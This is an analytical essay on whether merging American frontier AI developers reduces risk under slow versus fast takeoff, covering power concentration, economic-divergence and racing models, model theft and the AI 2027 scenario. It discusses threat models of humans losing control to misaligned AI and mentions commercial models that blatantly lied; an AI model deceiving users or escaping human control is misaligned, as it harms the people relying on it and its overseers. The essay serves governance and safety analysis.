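The aristocracy is a better precedent for losing influence without violence. David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. So owning capital at the start may not be enough to keep influence. Matthew Barnett argued in a comment on Kulveit's (2025) post about the paper that hardly anyone regrets the aristocracy's decline,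 so a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good too. But the aristocrats lost their power to other people, and they still lived in a society that needed human work.

In another reply to Davidson, one of the paper's authors disputed his assumption that solving alignment would settle the matter. This author expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, in which case competition could stop people from using a solution they already had. Davidson accepted that competition might push people to hand control to misaligned AI, and that culture might shift to approve of doing so. He still thought people would have strong reasons to resist and could respond as the problem developed.

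Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also expects more resistance. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the process worse but leaving out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. They do discuss why people might fail to coordinate, but he is right that the society they describe moves towards disaster with very little conflict. Resistance would be most effective early, while employers and governments still needed people's work.

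Davidson tried to construct the strongest case for everyone losing power. He imagined about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting and selling AI, with too many decision-makers to agree on stopping. He found this scenario coherent but unlikely, partly because he expects power to be more concentrated, which would make agreement easier.

By that reasoning, a merger would make it less likely that everyone loses power, because fewer people would have to agree to stop. But it would also concentrate power in those few people, and Davidson considers a small group with that much power the greater and more likely danger. If Kulveit is right that leaders may lose control of their own institutions, a merger may not even make it less likely that everyone loses power.

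### Sudden and gradual may be the wrong categories

In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar doubts that speed is the best way to sort these dangers. She thinks it matters more whether someone is deliberately seeking power or it becomes concentrated without anyone planning it. A group of politicians might follow a ten-year plan to turn a democracy into a dictatorship, which would be gradual but deliberate. Or companies might rush out extremely persuasive AI before anyone had developed defences, and within months most people could lose the ability to judge their own interests, without anyone having intended it.

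When a commenter suggested using time as the dividing line, Hadshar agreed that time correlates with her distinction but thought the two were still different. She admits that her distinction is messy and that a better one probably exists. Most real cases would involve some of both. She also separates power concentration from a power shift, in which many actors still hold power but none is human. She is unsure which of these gradual disempowerment would produce.

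Her distinction helps judge a merger in a slow takeoff. Someone with a ten-year plan to seize power would benefit greatly from a merger, because they would have to capture only one project and face fewer experts able to expose them. If nobody is seeking power and the danger is unplanned drift, a merger at least creates an organisation that could try to stop the drift. But a government deciding whether to merge its developers cannot know who will be running the project ten years later.

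## How a slow takeoff can concentrate power without a merger

In a slow takeoff, a merger causes most of the concentration of power only if several developers would otherwise stay close together. If one developer would gradually pull ahead anyway, a merger would mostly make that concentration happen sooner. How much a merger adds therefore depends partly on whether small leads tend to shrink or grow over time.

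### An argument from the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leader could gain decisive power without a sudden jump in capability. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the transition to advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. A century of change would then take between ten years, which is a slow takeoff, and one year, which is closer to a fast takeoff.

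According to Kokotajlo, there were several times in the last 300 years when the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If change is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should give the same advantage that thirty years gave then. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take decisive power.

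He admitted that he was not a historian, and the comparison is hard to check. An army sent back thirty years would soon need fuel and spare parts that nobody at the time could supply. But his argument would still hold under the weaker claim that a thirty-year lead in military technology has usually been a large advantage since about 1800.

He used a simple model to answer people who had told him that a project could pull ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project either publishes its discoveries or hoards them. Every project can use what the others publish, but only the leader can use what the leader hoards. The leader therefore has the most ideas to use, even if it makes a small share of the world's discoveries.

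Kokotajlo expected a hoard to last because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not become 10 or 100 times better at them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. A secretive project could also go years without selling much, as DeepMind did while losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thought one AI project would leak much less than a whole economy such as Britain's, which tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret.

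### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021).

Suppose a leader has 30 ideas its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If AI then speeds up research everywhere tenfold, the rival gains 100 ideas a year, and the leader's 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 ideas the rival lacks.

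The review compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with projects if each makes all its own discoveries. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published research, most of its acceleration is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks a lot.

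This undoes the argument from history. Before the speed-up, a three-year lead was a tenth of the thirty years needed for decisive power. After a tenfold speed-up, the requirement falls to three years, but the lead falls to about four months, which is still only a tenth of the requirement. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

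The same point applies to the capability gaps calculated earlier for a fast takeoff. Those figures are based on the assumption that the follower repeats the leader's path a fixed number of months later. This is reasonable if each company automates its own research in secret, but less so if both depend mostly on published ideas.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain decisive power. Christiano had agreed with him that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo answers that a company would not have to fight its government if it could capture that government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". His revised view therefore depends on how concentrated research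 already is and how much of it stays secret, both of which takeoff speed affects but does not determine.

#### How fast rivals can copy

He still expects copying to be slow. In a discussion of Davidson's Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, he argued that imitation happens at human speed. If a country were progressing at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to reverse-engineer one of its products, which would be obsolete by then. Spies would also find fewer people to recruit once AI had taken over the research.

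Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, and that designing something from clues should be easier than designing it from nothing. Kokotajlo accepted that equally good AI on both sides would speed up copying almost as much as invention, but he had in mind a leader with superintelligence and rivals some months behind.

He also granted that if the software explosion fizzled out and industry then took many years to transform, the countries behind might catch up, or nearly. He doesn't expect this, but it is the most like a slow takeoff of the futures the two discussed. He gives the followers a reasonable chance in it, even though he takes the possibility of a decisive lead very seriously.

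### The RAND model of decisive economic advantage

These arguments don't settle how strong the forces that widen a lead are compared with those that close it. Sytsma (2026) modelled both sets of forces in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, for RAND, an American policy research organisation. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance. It can arise without an intelligence explosion, and it does not by itself give the leader power to coerce others.

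The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and AI that can do any human job. It tracks three gaps between them:

- **Δx, the technology gap:** how much better the leader's AI is.
- **Δz, the deployment gap:** how much more the leader uses AI across its economy.
- **Δh, the hardware gap:** how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.

All the gaps are natural logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. They change as follows:

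**rate of change of Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)**

**rate of change of Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)**

**rate of change of Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh**

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They last for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade, after which the other terms determine the outcome.

The three λ terms describe what each gap does by itself. A negative value means the gap closes, because the follower copies the leader or catches up on investment. At λx = −0.14, for example, the technology gap would halve in about five years. A positive λx means the technology gap widens, because better AI helps the leader build still better AI.

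The remaining terms link the gaps. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), and better AI is easier to put to use (ρ). The income gap, Δy, lets the richer economy buy more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage slows deployment with strength τ. The first equation contains the smaller of Δz and Δh because the leader can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run.

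The income gap depends on technology, how much AI is running, and ordinary capital such as factories. If investment responds quickly, Δy equals Δx plus the smaller of Δz and Δh. If it responds slowly, a given lead in AI takes longer to make the leader richer.

#### When a lead keeps growing

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that λx and λz are both negative, so either gap would close by itself. For a given technology gap, deployment settles where the push from better technology balances its own tendency to close, which happens when Δz = ρ × Δx / |λz|. Putting this into the first equation shows that the technology gap widens if:

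**βρ > λx × λz**

Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves technology and technology increases use. The right side is the strength of the two forces closing the gaps, and it is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers. If the loop is stronger than those forces, any lead grows, however small.

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. A richer leader buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns more from it and becomes richer still. The same steps show that the gap widens if:

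**βμ > λx × (λh + μ)**

A shortage of hardware can therefore protect the leader as well as slow it down. This hardware moat can work even if the follower is good at copying technology.

Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented cases. Two are especially useful here because in both, all three gaps would close by themselves.

| | Development flywheel | Stable gap |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.2 each | −0.15 each |
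| Learning from use (β) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Deployment from better technology (ρ) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Hardware from income (μ) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Plentiful hardware: βρ and λx × λz | 0.81 and 0.04, so the lead grows | 0.08 and 0.0225, so the lead grows |
| Scarce hardware: βμ and λx × (λh + μ) | 0.09 and 0.02, so the lead grows | 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead shrinks |

In the flywheel case, the lead grows whether or not hardware is scarce, but scarcity greatly slows its growth. The logarithmic gaps between leader and follower double about every year when hardware is plentiful and about every four and a half years when it is scarce. At the slower rate, a leader that starts out 65% richer than the follower would be a hundred times richer after roughly 14 years.

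The stable gap would also diverge if hardware were not scarce. Even with the shortage, the logarithmic gaps take about 32 years to halve, so a leader that began 65% richer would still be about 38% richer after twenty years. Raising μ from 0.05 to just 0.065, roughly equivalent to investing 6.5% of national income in AI hardware instead of 5%, would make the lead grow.

### What the simulations found

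Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering twenty years, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, but stays below a hundredfold income gap | Hundredfold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
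| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

The lead shrinks in only about a fifth of runs, whatever the head start. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades. In the runs in between, the lead is growing, but after twenty years the leader is on average only about 30% richer.

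Technology is self-reinforcing in 96% of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap. In the other 82 runs, the hardware moat almost always causes the gap. Only two of them depend on the development flywheel alone, because a country that deploys AI so quickly soon runs short of hardware.

#### The choice of range matters

The 96% figure depends heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five in eight draws were positive, which makes technology self-reinforcing. Within his ranges, any positive λx makes the lead grow whatever the other values are, so at least 62% of runs were bound to diverge.

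About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78%, reach a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have a negative λx, and 82 of those, or roughly 5%, reach it. So someone who thinks technology will probably not reinforce itself has little reason to be alarmed by the headline figures. If only one draw in ten were positive and nothing else changed, about 13% of runs would reach a hundredfold gap, and nearly two-fifths of those would do so without self-reinforcement.

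The upper limit of 0.50 is debatable too. Sytsma took an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and used a figure near the middle. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the extra speed would survive as a lasting gap. The result is the speed at which the technology gap would grow, but in the equation λx multiplies the existing gap. The two growth rates match only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that, the equation makes the leader pull away faster than the estimate implies.

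Most of the other ranges have some basis in history, such as smartphone adoption for λz and the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres for λh. There was no evidence to use for β and ρ, which drive the flywheel, so he let both vary from 0 to 1.

The rates also stay constant however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the follower fell further behind, the leader might end with a very large but finite lead. The hundredfold results may therefore overstate how large a lead would grow, particularly if AI software has a ceiling, as it does in the models of a software intelligence explosion.

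#### Self-reinforcement without a fast takeoff

Some self-reinforcing runs are too slow to count as fast takeoff. A technology gap growing through self-reinforcement alone takes about seven years to double at λx = 0.1, and 17 months even at the maximum of 0.5. In a shorter post with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about ten years for a self-reinforcing lead to become a hundredfold income gap, although some take only three. Without self-reinforcement, the median is about 14.5 years.

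These are the time scales of a slow takeoff, so the premise that several competitors stay close together can fail even if nobody makes a sudden leap. A lead that looks harmless for the first few years may keep growing long afterward.

#### Whether the follower can stop it

A slow divergence at least leaves time to respond. Sytsma tested two policies, each starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The first, full-stack denial, combines limits on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's technological progress and its construction of new hardware. The second, ecosystem containment, uses common standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to restrict where the leader can deploy its AI.

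| Policy, at full strength | Hundredfold gaps averted, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gaps averted, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial works very well against leads that depend on hardware and deployment, because it weakens several links in the loop at once. It fails to prevent most self-reinforcing leads and delays those by little more than a year on average.

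Part of this contrast comes from the policy sizes he chose. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the positive draws of λx average 0.25, so technology usually remains self-reinforcing and the lead keeps growing. A government that could slow AI research itself by more than this would do better. Strong denial averts about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases if it starts early enough, but that share falls quickly as the gap widens.

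### From countries to companies

The leader and follower in the model are national blocs, so its results do not directly show whether one American company would outgrow the others. A country could be a hundred times richer than its rival and still have courts, elections and several competing AI companies. Power would end up with a few people only if something else also happened inside the leading country.

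Some of the same loops probably operate between companies, and a few may be stronger there. A company can put most of its revenue into chips, a far larger share than any country would, which makes the hardware moat more dangerous. But a company that has fallen behind can raise money from investors who believe in its prospects, so its hardware spending depends less on its current income. Ideas also move more easily between companies in one country, because staff change jobs and engineers study competitors' products. In the stable-gap case, doubling the strength of technological catch-up to λx = −0.30 would raise the threshold for μ, above which the lead grows, from about 0.064 to 0.09.

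In an appendix to his Forethought essay, Davidson considers the more extreme possibility that a single company could outgrow the whole world. The company would first have to turn an early lead in automating AI research into a monopoly on frontier AI. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion.

If the company acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a competitor caught up, that capital would have to double every month. Davidson thought capital was more likely to double about once a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need to keep its monopoly for nearly nine years. He later found faster doubling more plausible, because the relevant AI would come after a software explosion, but he still considers the whole scenario unlikely. Nine years is a long time for a government to leave such a company alone,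 although the company would spend those years making itself hard to do without.

### What a merger would do in the model

Sytsma does not consider mergers, so this is an inference from his equations. A merged American project would have more resources, which would give the United States a larger head start over a foreign follower. But neither of his conditions for divergence depends on the head start. In the simulations, lengthening it from 3 to 24 months barely changed the proportion of runs in which the lead shrinks, though with fast investment it raised the proportion reaching a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. So by lengthening the head start, a merger would enlarge a lead that was already growing but would not make a shrinking lead grow.

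A merger could change the regime by slowing diffusion. Davidson argues in a Forethought essay that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a well-coordinated effort to stop others copying its technology, and that competition between American companies would work against this. In his example, American AI instructs workers in German factories on how to build better robots. If several American companies compete for the work, the German firms may keep most of the gains, whereas a single company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of them itself. Either way, the robots are made in Germany, where others can learn from them.

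In the discussion of the same Forethought essay, Davidson adds that a project's incentive to restrict foreign customers depends on its structure. If one company did all the inventing and sold the results, it would have a strong reason to stop foreign customers from using its AI to copy its inventions. If a single project only sold access to its AI, and other American companies did the inventing, it would gain by selling to their German competitors too, and the government would have to step in to prevent those sales.

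Suppose a merger weakened diffusion in the stable-gap case, where λx starts at −0.15. Once λx rose above −0.10, the lead would grow instead of shrinking. But even at −0.05, the logarithmic gaps would double only about every 25 years, so within two decades the switch from a shrinking lead to a growing one would matter less than it sounds.

A merger could also slow the leader down. If the merged project restricted access to its AI, fewer people would use it, and the leader would earn and learn less from deployment. Bureaucracy or a loss of innovation could slow its technical progress too. The equations do not show which effects would be larger, because nobody has estimated how a merger would change λx or β.

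A merger removes the domestic followers immediately. If one company would have left them far behind after ten or fourteen years anyway, the merger concentrates power within the country that much sooner. Those years matter because they include the period when the gap is still small and government action is most effective.

### Would the market end in a monopoly anyway?

The rising cost of training could also reduce the number of frontier developers, perhaps eventually to one, as fewer companies can afford it. The forum post *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?* argues that scale is "all-dominant" and that competitors could copy any of OpenAI's algorithms within 6 to 12 months. It therefore predicts that mergers will leave two or three large developers, and that a few years later there may be just one in the United States and one in China.

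This prediction combines fast diffusion of ideas with concentrated power. If everyone soon has the same ideas, the company with the most chips wins, much as in the hardware moat. So rapid copying doesn't guarantee that power stays spread out, though it stops a company from dominating through secret methods alone.

One commenter on the post estimated that a single training system might cost $200 billion to $1 trillion by 2027–2029. That cost would exclude nearly everyone. But the commenter added that investors would commit $200 billion only after AI had been very successful, and that such success might let each company raise even $1 trillion on its own. Another commenter noted that matching a given model gets cheaper over time, so a company willing to be slightly behind can spend much less, and that Nvidia seems to limit how many chips any one competitor can buy.

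In a Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar accept that economies of scale will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. Their main reply is that if selling AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can share the market and both cover their costs. For example, if revenue is $500 billion and training costs each company $200 billion, two companies would take $250 billion each and make a profit, while three would take about $167 billion each and make a loss.

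The calculation assumes that total revenue stays the same when a second company enters, but competition usually lowers prices. If lower prices cut total revenue by a third in this example, two companies would also take in about $167 billion each, and only one could survive. A second company is therefore safe only if revenue is well above twice the cost, or if the two companies' products are different enough to avoid a price war.

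The Forethought note also points out that a single developer might save money by not paying for the same training twice, but that competition might produce enough extra innovation to be worth the added cost. This gives a government or a large customer a reason to want several developers. Investors have less reason to keep a weaker company in business, since they care about their own returns and not the benefits of competition to everyone else.

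The last obstacle is antitrust law. Davidson and Hadshar observe that monopolies face strong legal pressure by default, so two leading companies could not simply agree to combine. The law gives less protection against a company that wins the whole market with a better product, and a government that wanted a merger for national security could set the law aside. Antitrust cases also take years to decide, but in a slow takeoff a government has years to bring one.

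## How takeoff speed changes the safety benefits of a merger

The argument also assumes that a merger lowers the risk of losing control to AI substantially in a fast takeoff but only slightly in a slow one. This reduction in risk is the change in L in the net-value formula. A merger could lower the risk by reducing racing, by giving the leader more time to pause, or by leaving thieves fewer targets.

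### Less racing

Racing harms safety when a developer skips precautions for fear that a rival will finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much developers would cut back on precautions.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ (mu). Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

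A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters in the race compared with cutting precautions. When μ is small, a team can win by cutting precautions.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that n teams have all chosen the same s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon). Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is a slightly greater chance of disaster if it wins, which comes to ε/n because it wins one time in n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

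**s = μ / (e × n)**

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so the precautions it skips are less likely to matter.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1:

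| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. But once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' as well does not always increase the risk. In the table, it lowers the risk when enmity is 0.5 and makes no difference when enmity is 1.

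Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk, and the paper recommends encouraging groups to merge. But having more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. If μ is 6 and e is 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

A merger of American companies would leave at least one Chinese competitor. If four American companies merged and faced one Chinese company, and every developer knew the others' capabilities, the risk would fall from 67% to 42% at an enmity of 0.5. But if the merger made the contest more hostile and raised enmity to 1, the risk would stay at 67% even though the domestic race had ended.

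In the model, teams cut precautions only to beat a rival. A single team is therefore perfectly safe by assumption, so the model cannot show whether a lone project would be careful. A real project could still make honest mistakes, and Forethought points out that teams inside it might race one another.

#### Racing for months or for years

The model assumes that the first AI is so powerful that the race ends when someone builds it. This fits a fast takeoff, in which a company that spends a few extra weeks on testing might lose the lead for good. In a slow takeoff, a company that comes second can still sell a similar product and catch up later, so companies have less reason to take risks.

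However, Armstrong and colleagues describe the race to the bottom as a ratchet, in which each team repeatedly cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others. A slow takeoff would give companies years to do this. A takeoff of a few months might end before they had reacted to each other more than once or twice, although they would start it with whatever habits they had already formed. The assumption that a merger brings little safety in a slow takeoff therefore holds only if something else counteracts these repeated cuts.

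Regulation might do that, and so might competition over safety, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few recruits had done so. This is plausible, but he has an obvious interest in believing it.

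Aaron Scher, who commented on Davidson and Hadshar's note, wrote that he had seen no race to the top on safety in the previous year. He later noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, himself included, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against relying on consumer pressure, but he thought a government-led project would not do much better by default.

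### More draws from the urn

Scher also commented that building AGI is like drawing balls from an urn, some of which are catastrophic. He treats this risk as separate from racing, because more projects would mean more draws even if nobody felt pressure to hurry. If each draw has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one is 5% with one project, about 10% with two and 26% with six.

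The argument holds only if a misaligned system would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent. Scher thinks it would, because people die easily and give in to threats against their families, and because some new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, seem to favour the attacker. He doubts that an aligned system would offer much protection just because it was built three months earlier. He concedes that killing everyone with today's technology would be hard, but thinks extortion might be enough to seize power.

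Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She worries more about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson argued that one good project could be enough to make the others safe. It could share a method of alignment, find strong evidence of danger, or show that a company can be both safe and commercially successful, which would leave the others without an excuse. Scher estimated that these would have about a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk if they happened.

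The calculation with independent draws probably exaggerates the difference between one project and six. Companies that train their models in similar ways will tend to succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case six projects are no riskier than one. A merged project also draws more than once, because it trains a series of models. Six generations with an independent 5% risk each are as dangerous as six projects that each build one model with that risk. A merger therefore reduces the number of draws only if the merged project trains fewer models than the separate companies would have. Scher wants a project like this, which would inspect each system carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research and not train another until it is confident.

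A faster takeoff strengthens Scher's case for fewer projects and weakens Davidson's case for several. Davidson expects one company's success to help most before AI becomes superhuman, and a fast takeoff might leave only months before then. In that time, the company would have to find a solution and persuade its competitors to use it before any of them built something dangerous. If it had several years, it could publish its method, outsiders could test it and regulators could require it.

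Davidson later became more worried about racing, and now thinks two projects are probably better than either one or six. On Scher's figures, going from six projects to two removes most of the extra danger, and the second project can still check the first. Merging those two would reduce the danger by at most another five percentage points, and would remove that check.

### More time to pause

A leading developer can stop for safety work only until its nearest follower catches up, unless it is willing to lose the lead. That follower is probably another American company, but after a merger it would be a Chinese one. The extra time a merger gives is therefore the leader's lead over China minus its lead over its closest domestic rival.

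Suppose that the leader is three months ahead at home and nine months ahead of China, and that it spends its whole lead on a pause. The table shows how long the critical period would last, from human-level AI research to superintelligence:

| Critical period with no pause | With a three-month pause (no merger) | With a nine-month pause (merger) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 5 years | 5 years 3 months | 5 years 9 months |

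The merger nearly doubles the time available in the fast takeoff but adds about a tenth in the slow one. This difference is the clearest support for the claim that a merger does more for safety when takeoff is fast.

A merger might also lengthen the lead over China by pooling the American companies' chips. If pooling them doubled the effective compute of the leader's best systems, the gain would equal about three and a half months of progress at the normal pace, but only 11 days at ten times that pace. The merged project would also improve faster afterwards, but the immediate gain in time is largest in a slow takeoff, when extra time matters least.

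A lead improves safety only if the project is willing to use it to slow down or pause. Davidson and Hadshar warn that if the government merges the companies in order to beat China, it may find pausing politically harder, even with a larger lead. Some of their commenters expect the opposite. One points out that stopping a single project requires persuading fewer people, and another that a single project could more easily hold back a model while researchers investigated a warning sign. These commenters are imagining a project meant to make AI safe, but a government would most likely create one to beat its rivals.

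### Fewer targets for theft

A merged project would have one security system instead of several, and probably more help from the government. In an example Scher gives with invented odds, thieves have a 50% chance of stealing a merged project's model. If they had to divide their efforts among three companies, their chance against each might fall to 33%, but their chance of stealing at least one model would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The chance against each company would have to fall to about 21% for the three companies to be as safe as the merged project.

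This again assumes that the companies' risks of theft are independent. If all three used the same government-approved defences, thieves would probably be able to break into all of them or none. The overall chance of a theft would then be nearer 33%, below the merged project's 50%.

A merger could also make theft easier. In a reply in defence of the note, Davidson and Hadshar imagine three companies of 100 people each merging into a project that grows to 1,000 because the government funds it heavily to beat China. Spies would have more than three times as many people to try to recruit.

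Security may not require a merger. RAND grades the protection of AI models in five levels, the top two of which are meant to withstand attacks by national governments. The reply in defence of the note predicts that the US government will be able to provide the fourth level, and perhaps the fifth, to between two and five projects. Companies are some way from that level of protection. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of a fast takeoff, places its fictional leading company at the second level in early 2026, which protects it against low-priority attacks by capable hackers but not against a determined state.

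Thieves have more time in a slow takeoff. If they had a 50% chance of success each year, their chance of succeeding at least once would be 21% in a four-month takeoff and 97% in a five-year one. A merger that cut the yearly chance to 25% would lower these figures to 9% and 76%. The reduction would be larger in the five-year takeoff (21 percentage points) than in the four-month one (12 points).

But each theft matters more in a fast takeoff. At the normal pace of progress, a nine-month lead over China is a less than sixfold gap in effective compute. At ten times that pace, the same lead can become a more than 10-million-fold gap, and a thief who copies the latest model can close it at once. A stolen model could also speed up the thief's own research. In AI 2027, stealing an early research model would make China's AI research nearly 50% faster.

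A merger's security benefit may be greatest in a fast takeoff, provided the merger happens early. Defences against a foreign state probably take years to build, and a government that merged its developers mid-takeoff would be moving staff, chips and models between organisations just when theft would do the most damage.

### How China might respond

A merger would show China how much the United States cared about AGI. One commenter on the note argued that a model of a given capability should be equally tempting to steal no matter who built it. The reply was that the merger itself would give China reason to think that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate. China might then try harder to steal models, speed up its own research or merge its own developers. Forethought adds that China might do this faster and more efficiently than the United States.

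How strongly China reacts depends partly on the merger's purpose. The same commenter suggested that a project to make AI safe might alarm China less than a project to win. The person who replied agreed, but thought a merger to beat China was much more likely because so many people already talked in those terms.

In a slow takeoff, China would have years to respond with more chips, more money and a merger of its own. The lead that the American merger was supposed to protect could disappear before anyone needed it. In a fast takeoff, China could do much less to speed up its research in time. Its quickest responses would also be the most dangerous ones: theft, sabotage or a blockade of Taiwan. So a fast takeoff protects the lead from ordinary competition but makes a confrontation more likely.

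### Whether a slower project is safer

A merged project might be slower because of bureaucracy, which Davidson and Hadshar list as a reason to doubt that a merger would increase the American lead. One commenter, apparently the alignment researcher John Wentworth, thinks a merger would slow progress massively and considers this the most important point missing from their note. Davidson and Hadshar's side accepts the point as reasonable, but does not want delays that make a project less competent and slow safety work as much as everything else.

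The commenter's example is nuclear fusion. Supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, persuaded governments to spend most of the money on a few large machines, and he thinks this stopped research on better designs for about half a century. Others in the discussion replied that fusion in the 1960s also lacked good enough magnets, materials and computers. If so, the field may have centralised because fusion was hard, rather than progress being hard because the field centralised. The example is also a weak guide to AI because private companies can already afford very large training runs.

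Suppose that bureaucracy slowed American progress by 20%. A takeoff that would have lasted four months would take five, and a Chinese developer nine months behind would still be behind when it ended. In a slow takeoff, with AI advancing at its normal pace, the same slowdown would erase a nine-month lead in less than four years. A slow project is therefore more useful in a fast takeoff, where a small delay is valuable and China has little time to overtake the United States.

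### The merger in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues include a merger in one of their scenario's two endings. OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, finds signs that its best model is misaligned and holds it back. The US government puts rival companies' computing power under OpenBrain's control, and the project uses its remaining lead to build safer systems. The scenario ends well for humanity, although a small committee ends up with enormous power.

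Based on the scenario's starting figures, the merger would probably add little time. Other American companies begin three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In mid-2026, DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is about six months behind. If the nearest American rival is three months behind, removing it lengthens the longest possible pause from three months to six. If the nearest were more than six months behind, removing it would add nothing, because DeepCent would already be the closest follower. China also steals a model from OpenBrain, which shortens the lead, and the merger comes too late to prevent the theft.

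The extra chips matter less than one might expect because OpenBrain is well ahead on chips before the merger. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and almost half of that goes to a group of developers led by DeepCent. More chips would mainly help OpenBrain make up for time it had spent on safety.

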